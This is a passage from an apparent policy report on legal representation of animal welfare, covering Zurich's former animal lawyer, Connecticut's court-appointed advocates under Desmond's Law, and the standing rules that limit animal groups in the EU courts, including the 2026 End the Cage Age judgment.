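Zurich recorded more cruelty cases than any other canton, and Tier im Recht credited the animal lawyer. Zurich is also the most populous canton, which explains part of the difference from tiny Glarus, which never had more than two cases in a year. But population cannot explain why Valais, a medium-sized canton, had only six cases in nine years. The number of cases also depends heavily on how officials handle them. In Lucerne it fell from 38 to seven in a single year, which Annabelle's *Wie geht es dem Tier im Recht* (2010), a magazine article, attributes to a cantonal vet who settled cases administratively instead of referring them for prosecution. Either a watchful lawyer or a different vet might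 well have prevented that drop.

The evidence on penalties is weaker. Fines in 25 of Goetschel's cases averaged 520 francs, compared with a national average of 458 francs in 2006. He called the difference small and was not satisfied with it. The two figures cover different periods and possibly different mixtures of offences, so the office may not have caused the difference.

### Why Swiss voters rejected a nationwide animal lawyer

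Swiss Animal Protection, the national federation of animal welfare groups, collected almost 145,000 signatures for an initiative that would have required every canton to have an animal lawyer, either its own or one shared with other cantons. The country voted on the initiative on 7 March 2010.

*Volksabstimmung vom 7. März 2010* (2010), the official voter booklet from Switzerland's federal government (the Bundesrat), sets out the arguments for and against the initiative. Supporters argued that courts treated cruelty as a trivial offence. Only four of 318 investigations in 2008 had ended in a prison sentence, and the average fine for lesser offences was 439 francs. The accused could hire a lawyer, see the file and appeal, but nobody could do any of this for the animal. Supporters also told voters that penalties were clearly higher in Zurich than elsewhere, a stronger claim than Goetschel had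 made two years before.

The federal government replied that a lawyer acts only after someone has mistreated an animal, and that much mistreatment happens in private and is never discovered. It preferred prevention. An animal protection law in force since 2008 had introduced compulsory courses for some keepers, and required cantons to set up specialist offices and to report deliberate offences for prosecution. The government also thought each canton should decide for itself whether to have an animal lawyer. Its point about hidden abuse is true, but it applies to almost any crime committed at home, and few people would conclude that victims of those crimes need no representation. The specialist offices were a better argument against animal lawyers, since they might have done much of the same work.

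Burgos, Hirter and Schnyder (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, record that during the campaign, parties on the right and farming associations called the proposal superfluous and bureaucratic. Some opponents did not want to give animals even more rights, arguing that animals' cases already moved faster than those of humans. Some farmers in parliament took the proposal as a sign of distrust in their profession.

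The initiative lost in every canton, with 70.5% against on a turnout of 45.8%. Political allegiance mattered a good deal, but only 45% of Social Democrat supporters voted yes, even though their party had recommended it. In Zurich, the only canton with experience of such an office, the yes vote was 36.5%, according to the federal statistics office's *Tierschutzanwalt-Initiative*. That was higher than the national share but well below the 83% of 1991. Some Zurich voters may have been content with their own animal lawyer and seen no reason to impose one on other cantons.

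### How Zurich lost its animal lawyer

Goetschel had warned the campaigners that a vote could lead to the loss of Zurich's existing office, but he then campaigned for the initiative. The day after the result, three members of the cantonal parliament filed a motion to abolish his post.

The motion to abolish Zürich's animal lawyer turned out to be unnecessary, because a new federal code of criminal procedure was due to replace the cantonal ones in January 2011. The Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's reply, *Motion (Abschaffung des kantonalen Tieranwaltes)* (2010), explains that the code allows cantons to give party rights to additional authorities, but only if they are part of the administration or under state supervision. An independent lawyer in private practice is neither, so in May 2010 the cantonal parliament rewrote the section that had created the post. Ellner reports that members did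 not notice the effect on the post, whereas the cantonal government assumed that they knew what they were voting for. The federal government had told voters in March that cantons should remain free to have an animal lawyer, but by the following January the only one in the country was gone.

The canton gave the work to a lawyer inside its veterinary office, who was to spend about 40% of her time on criminal cases. She answers to the cantonal vet, who answers to the health minister. A health department spokesman conceded to a local newspaper that she, unlike Goetschel, would be subject to instructions, but he did not expect this to do any harm (Der Landbote, *Neues Regime unter Beobachtung*, 2010). The arrangement still exists. In a recent cruelty case before the Uster district court, the veterinary office appeared for the health department alongside the public prosecutor (Bezirksgericht Uster,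 *Urteil vom 21. August 2025*, 2025).

### Connecticut's courtroom advocates

In 2012 police in Connecticut found the body of a dog called Desmond in a rubbish bag. His owner admitted beating him and strangling him with his collar, and the court let the owner enter a programme that would clear his record after two years. In response the state passed Desmond's Law in 2016. Under the Connecticut General Statutes' *Appointment of advocate in proceeding re the welfare or custody* (2016), a court may appoint a separate advocate to represent "the interests of justice" in cruelty prosecutions and some other proceedings about the welfare or custody of a cat or dog. The judge can do this on their own initiative or at a party's request.

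The advocates are lawyers or supervised law students, and the state does not pay them. They review records, talk to vets and police, and make recommendations on charges, sentences and probation. They have no right of appeal. Jessica Rubin, a law professor who helped draft the law and runs the animal law clinic at the University of Connecticut, gives examples in *Desmond's Law* (2021). In some cases the clinic argued that owners had abandoned their animals, so that the town could rehome the animals instead of keeping them impounded until the trial ended. In another it recommended education for the defendant and training for her dog, so that the two could stay together.

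ABA Journal's *Court-appointed advocates make an impact on animal cruelty cases in Connecticut* summarises a report by Desmond's Army, a campaign group that follows cruelty cases through the courts. The report covers 533 cases from October 2016 to June 2025, with 171 appointments of advocates. In felony cases with an advocate, 63% of defendants went to jail, compared with 25% in felony cases without one.

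These percentages represent roughly 21 defendants in the 33 cases with an advocate and six in the 23 without. The gap is probably too wide to be due to chance. But judges decide when to appoint an advocate, and they may choose the worst cases, which would have ended in jail anyway. More than a third of all the cases in the report also involved violent crimes, so some defendants may have gone to jail mainly for what they did to people. Prosecutors had raised the charges in nine of the 33 cases with an advocate and one of the 23 without, which points more directly to the advocates' work.

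The report also seems incomplete. It lists 82 appointments for Rubin's clinic, while Rubin counts 215. It covers about 60 cases a year, although Connecticut Public's *What happens after animal abuse is reported?* (2026) puts the state's total at nearly 200 in 2025. One of the report's authors serves as an advocate.

Outcomes across the state show little sign of change. Between 2006 and 2016, 80% of cruelty cases were dismissed or not prosecuted, according to a legislative study reported by CBS News. In Connecticut Public's *Animal cruelty in CT is at a 'crisis' point, expert says* (2026), the vice president of Desmond's Army estimates that about 80% of cases in 2025 ended with little or no meaningful punishment. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they give no reason to think the law has greatly changed outcomes statewide. It could hardly have done so, since most cases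 in the group's own report had no advocate.

The legal scholar Justin Marceau objects that such programmes are punitive and add to the pressure for imprisonment. Rubin answers that advocates often recommend alternatives to jail, and her examples support this. But campaigners for the law present a higher rate of jail sentences as evidence of its success, so Marceau's worry is plausible.

The law would not help the 900 pigs, because it covers only cats and dogs. In March 2026, a committee approved a bill that would extend it to all companion animals but still exclude farm animals, although the state's criminal justice planners objected that more advocates would burden the courts. BillTrack50's tracking page for the bill, *An Act Concerning Service And Therapy Animals In Insurance Underwriting* (2026), which is named after another part of the bill, recorded no final passage by late May.

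### Germany's animal welfare commissioners

Several German states, including Baden-Württemberg, Brandenburg and Bremen, have an animal welfare commissioner (*Landestierschutzbeauftragte*). The commissioners advise ministries, publish reports and comment on draft rules, as two of them did on rules for turkeys. Bremen's commissioner complains in the state's *Tierschutzbericht zu Entwicklungen auf europäischer und nationaler Ebene* (2025) of missing or inadequate farm inspections and contradictory penalties. But commissioners generally cannot order a veterinary office to act, or take it to court if it refuses.

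In the dispute over the Bremen macaques, the commissioner only provided evidence for the authority. If the authority had granted the researcher his permit against her advice, she ordinarily could not have challenged it, although a recognised association in Bremen could have sued for a declaration. An Austrian ombudsperson could not have appealed under section 41 either, because that section does not cover the separate law on animal experiments.

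### Independence and access

Official advocates have a large advantage over associations because they see ordinary cases. A charity hears about a lenient fine only if somebody tells it, whereas Giefing received 757 penal orders and decisions in a year without having to ask, and could compare them. Nobody else outside the authorities can notice that one district fines people half as much as its neighbour for the same offence.

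The disadvantage is that the government whose decisions the ombudspersons challenge also pays for their office. Section 41 protects them from instructions and arbitrary dismissal, but it does not specify how many staff a state must provide. The state can either give the ombudsperson a legal unit or offer help from the administration's own lawyers, who may be colleagues of the people she is appealing against. In the early years, Tyrol's ombudsman also worked as an official vet in the state's veterinary directorate, according to Land Tirol's *Bericht Tierschutzombudsmann 2005/06*, and the state made him its bear manager as well. Section 41 now forbids work that could make an ombudsperson look biased, which should rule out such a combination of roles.

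Zurich had the most independent design, but a change in procedural law ended it. Its successor has the same access but is not independent, because its lawyer works for the cantonal vet. If the vet began to settle cruelty cases quietly, as Lucerne's reportedly did, the lawyer would have to contradict her boss to object. Connecticut's system has no budget for a hostile government to cut, but it depends on judges to appoint advocates and on volunteers having the time to serve.

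An official advocate and an association with a right to sue would cover each other's weaknesses quite well. The official could handle the hundreds of routine cases that no charity has the money to follow, and the association could go to court when the authority never investigates a farm or the official has too few staff to object. Politicians can still end either arrangement, as happened with Zurich's animal lawyer and North Rhine-Westphalia's association suits.

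## Why animal welfare groups are usually turned away by the EU courts

Many of the rules on how people treat animals in Germany or Austria come from the European Union, and only the EU courts in Luxembourg can declare them invalid. Cases from private claimants start in the General Court. The Court of Justice hears appeals and answers questions from national courts.

EU law has no equivalent of the German statutes that let recognised associations sue over animal welfare. An animal welfare group has to meet the same conditions as every other private claimant, which are set out in Article 263(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

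### The three routes in Article 263(4)

A member state can ask the courts to annul an EU act without showing that the act affects it. A person, company or association needs one of three routes, which Emiliou (2025), in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 12 June 2025*, sets out for the Court of Justice as one of its official legal advisers:

- The act is addressed to the claimant, for example a decision refusing a company's application.
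- The act is of direct and individual concern to the claimant.
- The act is a regulatory act that is of direct concern to the claimant and needs no implementing measures.

The Treaty of Lisbon added the third route in 2009. A "regulatory act" is a general rule that is not legislation, such as many of the detailed rules made by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Laws passed by the European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments vote, are not regulatory acts, so anyone else challenging one must also show individual concern. All three routes require an act to challenge, so the End the Cage Age campaign, which complained that the Commission had not proposed a promised ban on cages, needed a different kind of legal action.

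Direct concern requires that an act directly affect the claimant's legal situation and leave no discretion to the authorities that apply it, as MediaLaws' *Judicial Review in Diagonal Composite Procedures after Case C-97/23* explains. If the Commission allowed farmers to use pens as small as those of the 900 pigs, the farmers' legal position would change. But a charity that campaigns for pigs would have the same rights and duties as before, so the rule would not directly concern it.

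Two environmental groups and an Italian beekeepers' association failed on this point when they challenged the Commission's 2015 approval of sulfoxaflor, an insecticide. According to ClientEarth's *General court ruling* (2017), the General Court dismissed their case because the approval only allowed member states to authorise products containing the insecticide, so any risk to bees depended on what each state did next. The beekeepers might lose business, but the court said this affected their factual situation, not their legal one. The environmental groups could still campaign. One of them, Bee Life, had commented on the draft assessment of sulfoxaflor, but this did not help its case.

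### The Plaumann test

Individual concern is harder still to show. The test dates from 1963, when Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged a Commission decision about customs duties. The Court of Justice held that an act individually concerns someone other than its addressee only if it affects them because of attributes peculiar to them, or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, and so singles them out as it would an addressee. Plaumann did not meet this test because the decision affected it only through a trade that anyone could take up at any time.

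As a result, the more widely a harm is spread, the fewer people can sue over it. Lawyers call this the Plaumann paradox, and *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* (Labus, 2026) shows how it decided the *Carvalho* case. More than 30 people from several countries, and an association of Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe, argued that the EU's 2018 climate laws were too weak. They said that climate change harms each person differently, so each of them was individually concerned. The Court of Justice replied that such differences do not distinguish anyone in the required sense. This meant that no one could challenge the laws, because climate change affects everyone.

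The judges worried that a looser test would give everyone standing and make the word "individual" meaningless. Their concern about the wording is reasonable, but the Treaty does not define the word, and the strict definition is the court's own. In the early 2000s another Advocate General, Francis Jacobs, proposed granting standing when an act has a substantial adverse effect on the claimant's interests. The Court of Justice declined to adopt this test.

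Animal welfare cases fail the Plaumann test for a somewhat different reason. When a rule allows hens to be kept in cramped cages, it harms the hens, which cannot be claimants, rather than a large number of people who could. A human claimant can rely only on concern for the hens, which anyone may share. Jacobs's version would not obviously help, because the adverse effect would still have to be on the claimant's own interests.

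### When an association has standing

On 12 January 2026 the General Court restated the rules for associations in a case about Translarna, a medicine for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The Commission had refused to renew the medicine's authorisation because the EU's medicines agency no longer considered its benefits proven. An Italian association of patients' mothers asked the court to annul the refusal. Cuatrecasas' *The GCEU denies standing to a patients’ association* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the three situations in which an association can sue over a decision addressed to someone else, and the court's reasons for finding that none applied:

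- **A provision gives associations procedural rights.** The mothers had founded theirs the day after the decision, so it could not have used any such rights in the procedure.
- **The association represents members who could sue themselves.** The mothers were in the same position as all other parents of children with the disease, so the Plaumann test excluded them.
- **The decision affects the association's own position, particularly as a negotiator.** Only the manufacturer and the Commission had taken part in the procedure.

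The association's late founding made the case easy to dismiss, but an older association would probably have lost too, because the second and third reasons do not depend on when it was founded. The case is discouraging for animal welfare groups because the mothers had a far more personal stake in the medicine than a charity has in a rule about pigs, yet still lacked standing.

The association also pointed out that the court had let a patient group intervene in an earlier case about a medicine, which means supporting one side in a case that someone else has brought. According to Altius' *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* (2026), the court answered that an interest in the outcome is enough to intervene but not to sue.

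Taking part in the procedure before a decision does not necessarily help either. The conservation group WWF-UK relied on its participation when it challenged EU fishing rules. Labus explains that the court accepts this only if EU legislation gives the participant procedural guarantees, and that such a guarantee alone does not entitle the participant to challenge the content of the rules. A court might therefore rule that the Council should have consulted a group without considering whether the fishing limits were too high.

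Labus contrasts this with *Timex*, in which a watchmaker could challenge a measure on cheap imports partly because of its role in the investigation. Some critics see a double standard that favours business, but the legal scholar Mario Pagano considers this too simple, since the EU courts often reject companies' claims as well. Companies can fare better without any preference among the judges, because the Plaumann test depends on what sets an applicant apart, and a company is more likely than a campaign group to hold something distinctive, such as a trade mark or a licence.

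### The seal products case

In 2009 the EU banned most trade in seal products, largely because many Europeans objected to the suffering of hunted seals. The ban exempted products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Inuit organisations, hunters, fur companies and others asked the EU courts to annul the ban, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeal in October 2013.

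The claimants in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami and Others v European Parliament and Council* (2013) failed the test for standing at different stages. The General Court had found that the regulation did not directly concern the hunters, because it restricted the sale of seal products in the EU but did not forbid hunting. It directly concerned only four claimants, who traded in seal products from both Inuit and other hunters. Those four lacked individual concern because the regulation applied to them as it did to any other trader. They also could not use the route for regulatory acts, because Parliament and the Council had passed the regulation as legislation.

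The claimants argued that the Treaty of Lisbon was meant to open the courts to people like them. The Court of Justice found from the drafting history that the governments had wanted to keep the strict test for legislation. The claimants also relied on Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy. The court held that the article gives nobody an unconditional right to challenge EU legislation directly, according to CEJE, a centre for European legal studies in Geneva.

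In this case the strict standing rules stopped people from challenging a law that favours animals and had reduced their income. The asymmetry argument, that animal users can sue over too much protection while nobody can sue over too little, is therefore much weaker for EU legislation than for a German farm inspection. Neither a seal trader nor a seal charity can ordinarily challenge EU legislation directly. The imbalance returns when an EU body makes a decision about a particular company, because the company can sue as the addressee.

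### Animal protection groups and the chemicals agency

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to supply safety data on the substances they sell. The European Chemicals Agency, ECHA, can order further tests, including tests on animals, and a company can appeal such an order to the agency's Board of Appeal. The European Coalition to End Animal Experiments intervened before the Board in a dispute over the registration of triphenyl phosphate, a flame retardant, and in December 2013 asked the General Court to annul the Board's decision.

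The court dismissed this action, case T-673/13, as inadmissible in March 2015. The coalition's best hope was the first route in Article 263(4), which required it to be an addressee of the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial Activity 2015* (2016), the court held that a claimant is an addressee only if the decision expressly names it as one, or if the decision's provisions show that it is meant to bind the claimant and change the claimant's legal position. Intervening did not make the coalition an addressee. ECHA's list of cases records that the decision did not directly affect the coalition.

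The result follows from the case law, but it makes participation less useful than it appears. The coalition could tell the Board why a test was unnecessary, but if the Board made a legal mistake in its response, the coalition could not have it corrected. Groups are not guaranteed permission to intervene before the Board either. ECHA opposed one application in 2016, arguing that the Board should judge animal welfare groups by the criteria that the EU courts use for environmental groups.

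The French group One Voice brought two actions against ECHA over tests of sunscreen ingredients that manufacturers use only in cosmetics. The General Court rejected both in June 2021. According to the agency's list, the reason was the time limit for bringing an action, which is only two months under Article 263. The cases therefore do not settle whether One Voice had standing.

Symrise, a German manufacturer of the same ingredients, had standing because the agency's orders were addressed to it. According to one of the judgments of the General Court of the European Union, two science bodies linked to PETA intervened in support of Symrise. The courts refused to suspend the tests during the case because they saw no urgency. Symrise lost on the merits in November 2023.

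Companies often object to animal tests because the tests are expensive, so their interests can coincide with the animals'. Cruelty Free International, a campaign group, describes an appeal to the Board over tests that would have used between 400 and 1,200 rodents, some for up to two years. But a judge hears the arguments for the animals only if the company sues. If the company would rather do an unnecessary test than argue with its regulator, the groups have no case to join. They can complain to the European Ombudsman, as the coalition did about ECHA's procedures, but the Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the agency.

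### Internal review under the Aarhus Regulation

Environmental groups have an easier way in. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, an international agreement to which the EU belongs, requires access to justice in environmental matters. In 2006 the EU adopted the Aarhus Regulation to apply the convention to its own institutions. Under this regulation, a group can ask an EU body to reconsider an act that breaches environmental law, a procedure called internal review. Since 2021 it has worked like this:

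1. The group identifies an administrative act, meaning a measure with legal effects outside the institution that is not legislation. It can also complain that the institution unlawfully failed to adopt one.
2. The group shows that it qualifies. It must be independent and non-profit, have existed for more than two years, and have environmental protection as its primary stated aim.
3. Within eight weeks of the act, the group sends the institution a written request explaining how the act breaches environmental law.
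4. The institution normally has a further 16 weeks to reply with reasons.
5. If the group is dissatisfied, it can ask the General Court to annul the reply.

The last step avoids the Plaumann test because the reply is addressed to the group. But the court examines the reply, not the original act. If the group wins, the institution has to reconsider its position, but the pesticide approval or other act meanwhile remains in force.

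Before 2021 a group could request a review only of acts of "individual scope", such as an authorisation for one company's product, so most general rules were exempt. The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee had found that the EU was breaching the convention, partly because the Plaumann test was too strict. The EU responded by amending the regulation, but did not change the Plaumann test. The amended regulation also covers general rules and allows members of the public to request a review. They must show either that the act affects their rights in a way it does not affect the public at large, or that there is a sufficient public interest, with support from at least 4,000 people in five or more member states.

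The regulation defines environmental law by its contribution to the goals of EU environmental policy: the quality of the environment, human health, the careful use of natural resources, and international action on environmental problems. Animal welfare as such is not one of these goals. A group might obtain a review of a Commission measure that let manure from large pig farms pollute rivers, but probably not of one that let farms keep pigs too close together. A group whose main aim is animal welfare may also fail to qualify at the second step, even if its complaint is about river pollution.

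### Bees and modified soya

In 2016 Mellifera, a small German association for the protection of bees, asked the Commission for an internal review of its decision to extend the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. The Commission refused because the extension was a general rule. The Court of Justice upheld the refusal in September 2020, according to *Digging a moat to protect the castle walls* (Bechtel, 2020), a comment for the environmental law charity ClientEarth. The court also ordered Mellifera to pay the costs of Bayer, which had intervened on the Commission's side.

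The amendment removed that obstacle a year later, so a group like Mellifera could now obtain a review of a similar approval. It would have to base its case on bees as pollinators or as part of nature. If an insecticide made bees suffer without reducing their numbers or otherwise harming the environment, the group would have little in the regulation to rely on.

The General Court of the European Union (2018) held that rules about how genetically modified plants affect human or animal health can be environmental law. In 2015 the Commission authorised food and feed made from genetically modified soybeans, and the German group TestBioTech requested an internal review. The Commission declined to consider some of the group's objections because they concerned health rather than the environment. The court disagreed, reasoning that farmers have to grow modified plants before anyone can turn them into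 food or feed, so the plants are normally part of the natural environment.

This interpretation is generous and includes animal health. A group could probably use it to argue that a modified feed makes pigs ill. It would be much harder to extend to the size of a pen, because the court relied on the connection between the plants and the natural environment, and an indoor pen has no comparable connection. An animal can also have poor welfare without being ill, such as a sow that is free of disease but kept in a crate too narrow to turn around in.

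### The defence based on national courts

The Court of Justice defends its strict rules by arguing that the EU has a complete system of remedies. Someone who cannot sue in Luxembourg can bring a case in a national court and argue that the EU act is invalid. If the national judges think this may be right, they must refer the question to the Court of Justice. The claimant then gets a ruling on the merits without meeting the Plaumann test.

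Tobacco companies that lacked standing to challenge an EU directive directly still had their arguments considered by the Court of Justice through a national court. In 2023 the General Court held that companies in the British American Tobacco group were not individually concerned by a Commission directive that ended an exemption for flavoured heated tobacco. Two of the companies also challenged the Irish rules that put the directive into effect. Tobacco Control Laws' *PJ Carroll and Nicoventures Trading v. Minister of Health* reports that the Irish High Court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which upheld the directive.

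Critics answer that this route is much less reliable than a direct action. Jacobs pointed out that claimants cannot force a national court to refer a question and do not control how the judges word it. The case must also go from the national court to Luxembourg and back, which takes time and money. Another Advocate General, Michal Bobek, said that the Court of Justice takes no evidence in these proceedings and hardly ever hears expert witnesses, which makes the proceedings a poor way to examine a technical decision. He also thought the old division of work was out of date because the General Court has grown, with a reform adopted in 2015 providing for its number of judges to double by 2019.

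Bobek asked, with some irony, whether a claimant would do better to send its employees to vandalise a few shops. He was thinking of a French case in which activists were prosecuted for damaging containers of weedkiller. They argued in their defence that the EU rules on pesticides were invalid, and the French court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice assumes that a case will begin in a national court, so the defence holds for animal welfare groups only where national law gives them standing. The federation suing over carbon dioxide stunning in Lower Saxony might persuade the judges to refer the EU regulation on stunning to the Court, but a charity in Bavaria could not bring such a suit. In half of Germany's states, there may be nobody who can bring a case on behalf of animals.

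Labus describes a further problem with weak climate laws that seems to apply to animals too. If an EU law sets only a minimum and lets member states go further, a national court will rarely need to know whether the minimum is too low. Many EU rules on farm animals set such minimums. The regulation on stunning is a better candidate for a reference because it expressly permits the method the federation wants to stop.

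### Whether recent rulings have loosened the test

In June 2025 Emiliou invited the Court of Justice to reconsider the Plaumann case law in the tobacco companies' appeal. He thought the basic idea was sound but its application was too strict and inconsistent. According to Labus, he wanted the court to organise its scattered rulings, stop requiring that the affected group be closed to new members, and treat non-profit organisations and non-economic interests the same way as companies and economic interests.

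The court did not take up most of this. It clarified when an existing right, such as a marketing authorisation, can distinguish its holder, and held that the holder can be individually concerned even if others have similar authorisations. This may help companies in regulated industries, but few animal welfare groups hold such rights.

In other cases, the EU courts have applied the old test without much hesitation. In October 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a Dutch company's challenge to a tax directive for lack of individual concern (*Fugro NV v Council of the European Union*, 2025). The Translarna order followed in January 2026. A month later the General Court turned away a challenge to a waste water directive by EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry's federation (AESGP, *The General Court’s procedural decision does not resolve the UWWTD’s fundamental flaws*,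 2026). EFPIA is a large and well-funded industry group, so its defeat is some evidence that the test doesn't keep out only campaigners.

Some claimants have looked for help to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it allowed an association of older Swiss women to bring a climate case even though none of the individual women in the case qualified as a victim. The General Court has since declined to follow this in a case about the rule of law, because the EU has not joined the human rights convention. Appeals in that case and a similar one were pending when Labus wrote. Even a favourable ruling might not extend to animals, because the Strasbourg court's reasoning rests on human rights and it has refused to apply its exception for climate associations to ordinary pollution.

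The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to abolish the requirement of individual concern. Labus doubts that the member states will agree. Even if they did, animal welfare groups would still have to show direct concern, which the groups that challenged sulfoxaflor failed to do. Extending internal review to animal welfare law would be a more promising reform, because it would require amending the Aarhus Regulation rather than the Treaty, and a group that received an unsatisfactory reply could sue as its addressee.

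## The End the Cage Age ruling and other ways into the EU courts

On 25 November 2026, the General Court in Luxembourg ruled that the European Commission had broken EU law. The Commission had promised to propose a ban on cages for farm animals, but it missed its own deadline and never set a new one. A committee of citizens brought the case, T-151/24, and got a decision on the merits, which animal welfare groups rarely get in the EU courts. But the court was enforcing a rule that protects people who take part in citizens' initiatives and does not concern animals.

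### From the signatures to the judgment

A European citizens' initiative is a formal request for the Commission to propose legislation. The Commission has to respond if at least a million people sign, with a minimum number in at least seven member states. According to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026), a Danish news report, a citizens' committee of at least seven people from seven countries organises each initiative.

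Compassion in World Farming, the group that Peter Roberts founded, launched End the Cage Age in 2018, and more than 170 organisations have supported it. The initiative asked the EU to phase out all cages on farms by 2027, help farmers pay for the change and hold imports to the same standards. About 1.4 million people signed it, and the organisers submitted it in October 2020. According to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*, it was the sixth of 76 registered initiatives to collect enough signatures since the procedure began in 2012.

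In June 2021 the Commission announced that it intended to propose legislation by the end of 2023 to phase out and then prohibit cages for every kind of animal the initiative covered. It had not made such a complete commitment in response to any other initiative, but it missed the deadline for the proposal.

In November 2023 the committee had asked the Commission whether it still meant to act and, if so, when, and had also asked to see the file. On 5 February 2024 Stella Kyriakides, the commissioner responsible, replied that the Commission still intended to act but needed more time to prepare and consult, particularly with the farming sector. She gave no new date and refused access to the file.

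The committee sued on 16 March 2024. It asked the court to declare that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt a new timeline, and to annul the Commission's refusal to show it the file (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 16 March 2024*, 2024). It did not ask the court to order a ban on cages or a proposal for one. Such a request would have had little chance. Vogiatzis (2020) explains that the Court of Justice had held in *Puppinck*, a 2019 case about another initiative, that the Commission does not have to propose what a successful initiative asks for.

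Five judges heard the case on 5 March 2026. They pressed the Commission on why it had given no clear timeline, according to The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group whose lawyers represented one of the organisations supporting the committee. The Commission argued that the timeline in its 2021 communication was indicative, not binding. The judges ruled against the Commission nearly nine months later.

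### Why the citizens' committee could sue

The committee's main claim was an action for failure to act, which asks the EU courts to declare that an EU institution unlawfully did nothing. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the procedure:

1. The claimant calls on the institution to take a particular step.
2. The institution has two months to define its position.
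3. If it does not, the claimant has another two months to go to court.
4. If the claimant wins, the institution must take the measures needed to comply with the judgment. The court does not take the step itself.

Private claimants can complain only that the institution failed to address an act to them, other than a recommendation or an opinion. The courts have extended this, but only to acts that would concern them directly and individually. An animal welfare group that wants the Commission to propose a cage ban therefore faces much the same obstacles as one that wants a regulation annulled.

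JURDI, an association of lawyers founded in 2024 to promote respect for international law in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, called on the EU institutions to act over Gaza and sued when they did not respond as it wished. The General Court recently dismissed the case as manifestly inadmissible because JURDI lacked standing. Verfassungsblog's *Time to Rethink Locus Standi* (2026) accepts that this decision follows existing case law, but argues that the court should let organisations sue in the public interest over human rights. Because the proposed reform concerns human rights, it might not help a group concerned with the welfare of hens.

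Unlike JURDI, the End the Cage Age committee had a formal role in the procedure. Article 15(2) of the regulation on citizens' initiatives requires the Commission to respond to a successful initiative in a communication, to include a timeline if it intends to act, and to notify the organisers. The committee was asking for an update to a reply that the Commission had to give it. That is probably why it could sue when an ordinary campaign group could not, since its position was close to that of a company whose application an authority has left unanswered.

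InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-151/24 (End the Cage Age vs Comisión)* (2026) reproduces the court's headings for the judgment, which include two more findings that helped the committee. First, the court found that the Commission had not taken a position on the committee's request, even though the commissioner had written back. A clear refusal would normally have ended the failure to act, and the committee would have had to seek annulment of the refusal instead. Second, the court found that a new timeline would have binding legal effects. If it had been only a statement of political plans, as the Commission's argument at the hearing implied, not producing one would not have been a failure to adopt a binding act.

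Organisers of initiatives had been able to bring cases before. *Puppinck* established that judges can review the Commission's reply to an initiative. The committee behind Minority SafePack, an initiative for Europe's minorities, later challenged the Commission's reasons for declining to propose legislation. It lost its final appeal on 5 June 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2025). End the Cage Age had a stronger case on the merits because the Commission had agreed to propose legislation. The judges only had to decide what that decision required of the Commission, without second-guessing a political choice.

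### A duty to give citizens a timetable

According to the General Court of the European Union's press release *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026), the Commission must set out a timeline for all the measures it intends to take in response to a European citizens’ initiative. This duty lasts as long as the Commission intends to act, so when the original dates pass, it must amend its communication to give new ones.

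The court reasoned that a timeline allows the Commission to keep citizens informed and the European Parliament to assess progress. Citizens also need one to take part effectively in the public debate, which is the purpose of the initiative procedure. The same reasoning would apply to an initiative about minority languages, or to one demanding that farmers be free to use cages, because it does not depend on how hens or sows live.

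The Commission can therefore comply by publishing new dates, however distant. It may also be able to escape the duty by announcing that it no longer intends to ban cages. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) makes this point and warns that the ruling could discourage the Commission from setting dates when it promises legislation. The worry is reasonable, because the Commission can avoid missing deadlines by not setting them. But the committee has at least made it unlawful for the Commission to stay silent. The Commission would still have to explain a refusal, and publicly abandoning a promise to 1.4 million people is politically harder than letting a deadline slip.

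The court rejected the committee's claim for access to the file. The committee had asked to see the file after reports of lobbying by agricultural interests. It relied on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives every person access to their own file. The judges held that a person can use this right without facing an unfavourable decision, but that it does not cover the preparation of general measures, such as a reply to an initiative or a possible legislative proposal.

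In *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*, Apelblat (2026) thinks the committee would probably have won if it had relied instead on the EU's regulation on public access to documents. That regulation would have suited the request better, since the person asking does not need any connection with the file. But it has exceptions, including one for documents whose release would seriously undermine a decision still in progress, so success was far from certain.

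Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law within two months and ten days of receiving the judgment, so the deadline is early February 2027 at the earliest. No appeal was reported in the two days after the ruling.

### What the Commission has planned

In its livestock strategy of July 2026, published before it lost the case, the Commission set itself two deadlines for new welfare rules: December 2026 for broilers and laying hens, and July 2027 for pigs. It plans to phase out cages for hens and replace crates for pigs with pens. The strategy gives no dates for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese or quail, as Økologisk Nu points out, so the judgment matters most for them. The Commission may also find it easiest to drop its intention to act for these animals.

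A leaked draft suggests that change will be slow even for hens. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports a 12-year transition, which would end 13 years after the initiative's target date. Olga Kikou, a substitute representative of the citizens' committee, objects that nearly two thirds of the industry is already cage-free. She asks what such a timetable would mean for sows, more than 90% of which give birth in cages. The Commission's work programme for 2027, published on 4 November 2026, lends some support to her concern about pigs, because it does not mention the promised revision of standards for hens, broilers or pigs. The omission matters less for hens, because their proposal was due before 2027.

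### Joining a case and starting one

The animal welfare organisations Eurogroup for Animals, Animal Equality Italia and Lega Anti Vivisezione intervened in court to support the committee. As interveners, they could not add their own claims, and their right to argue depended on the committee's claim being admissible.

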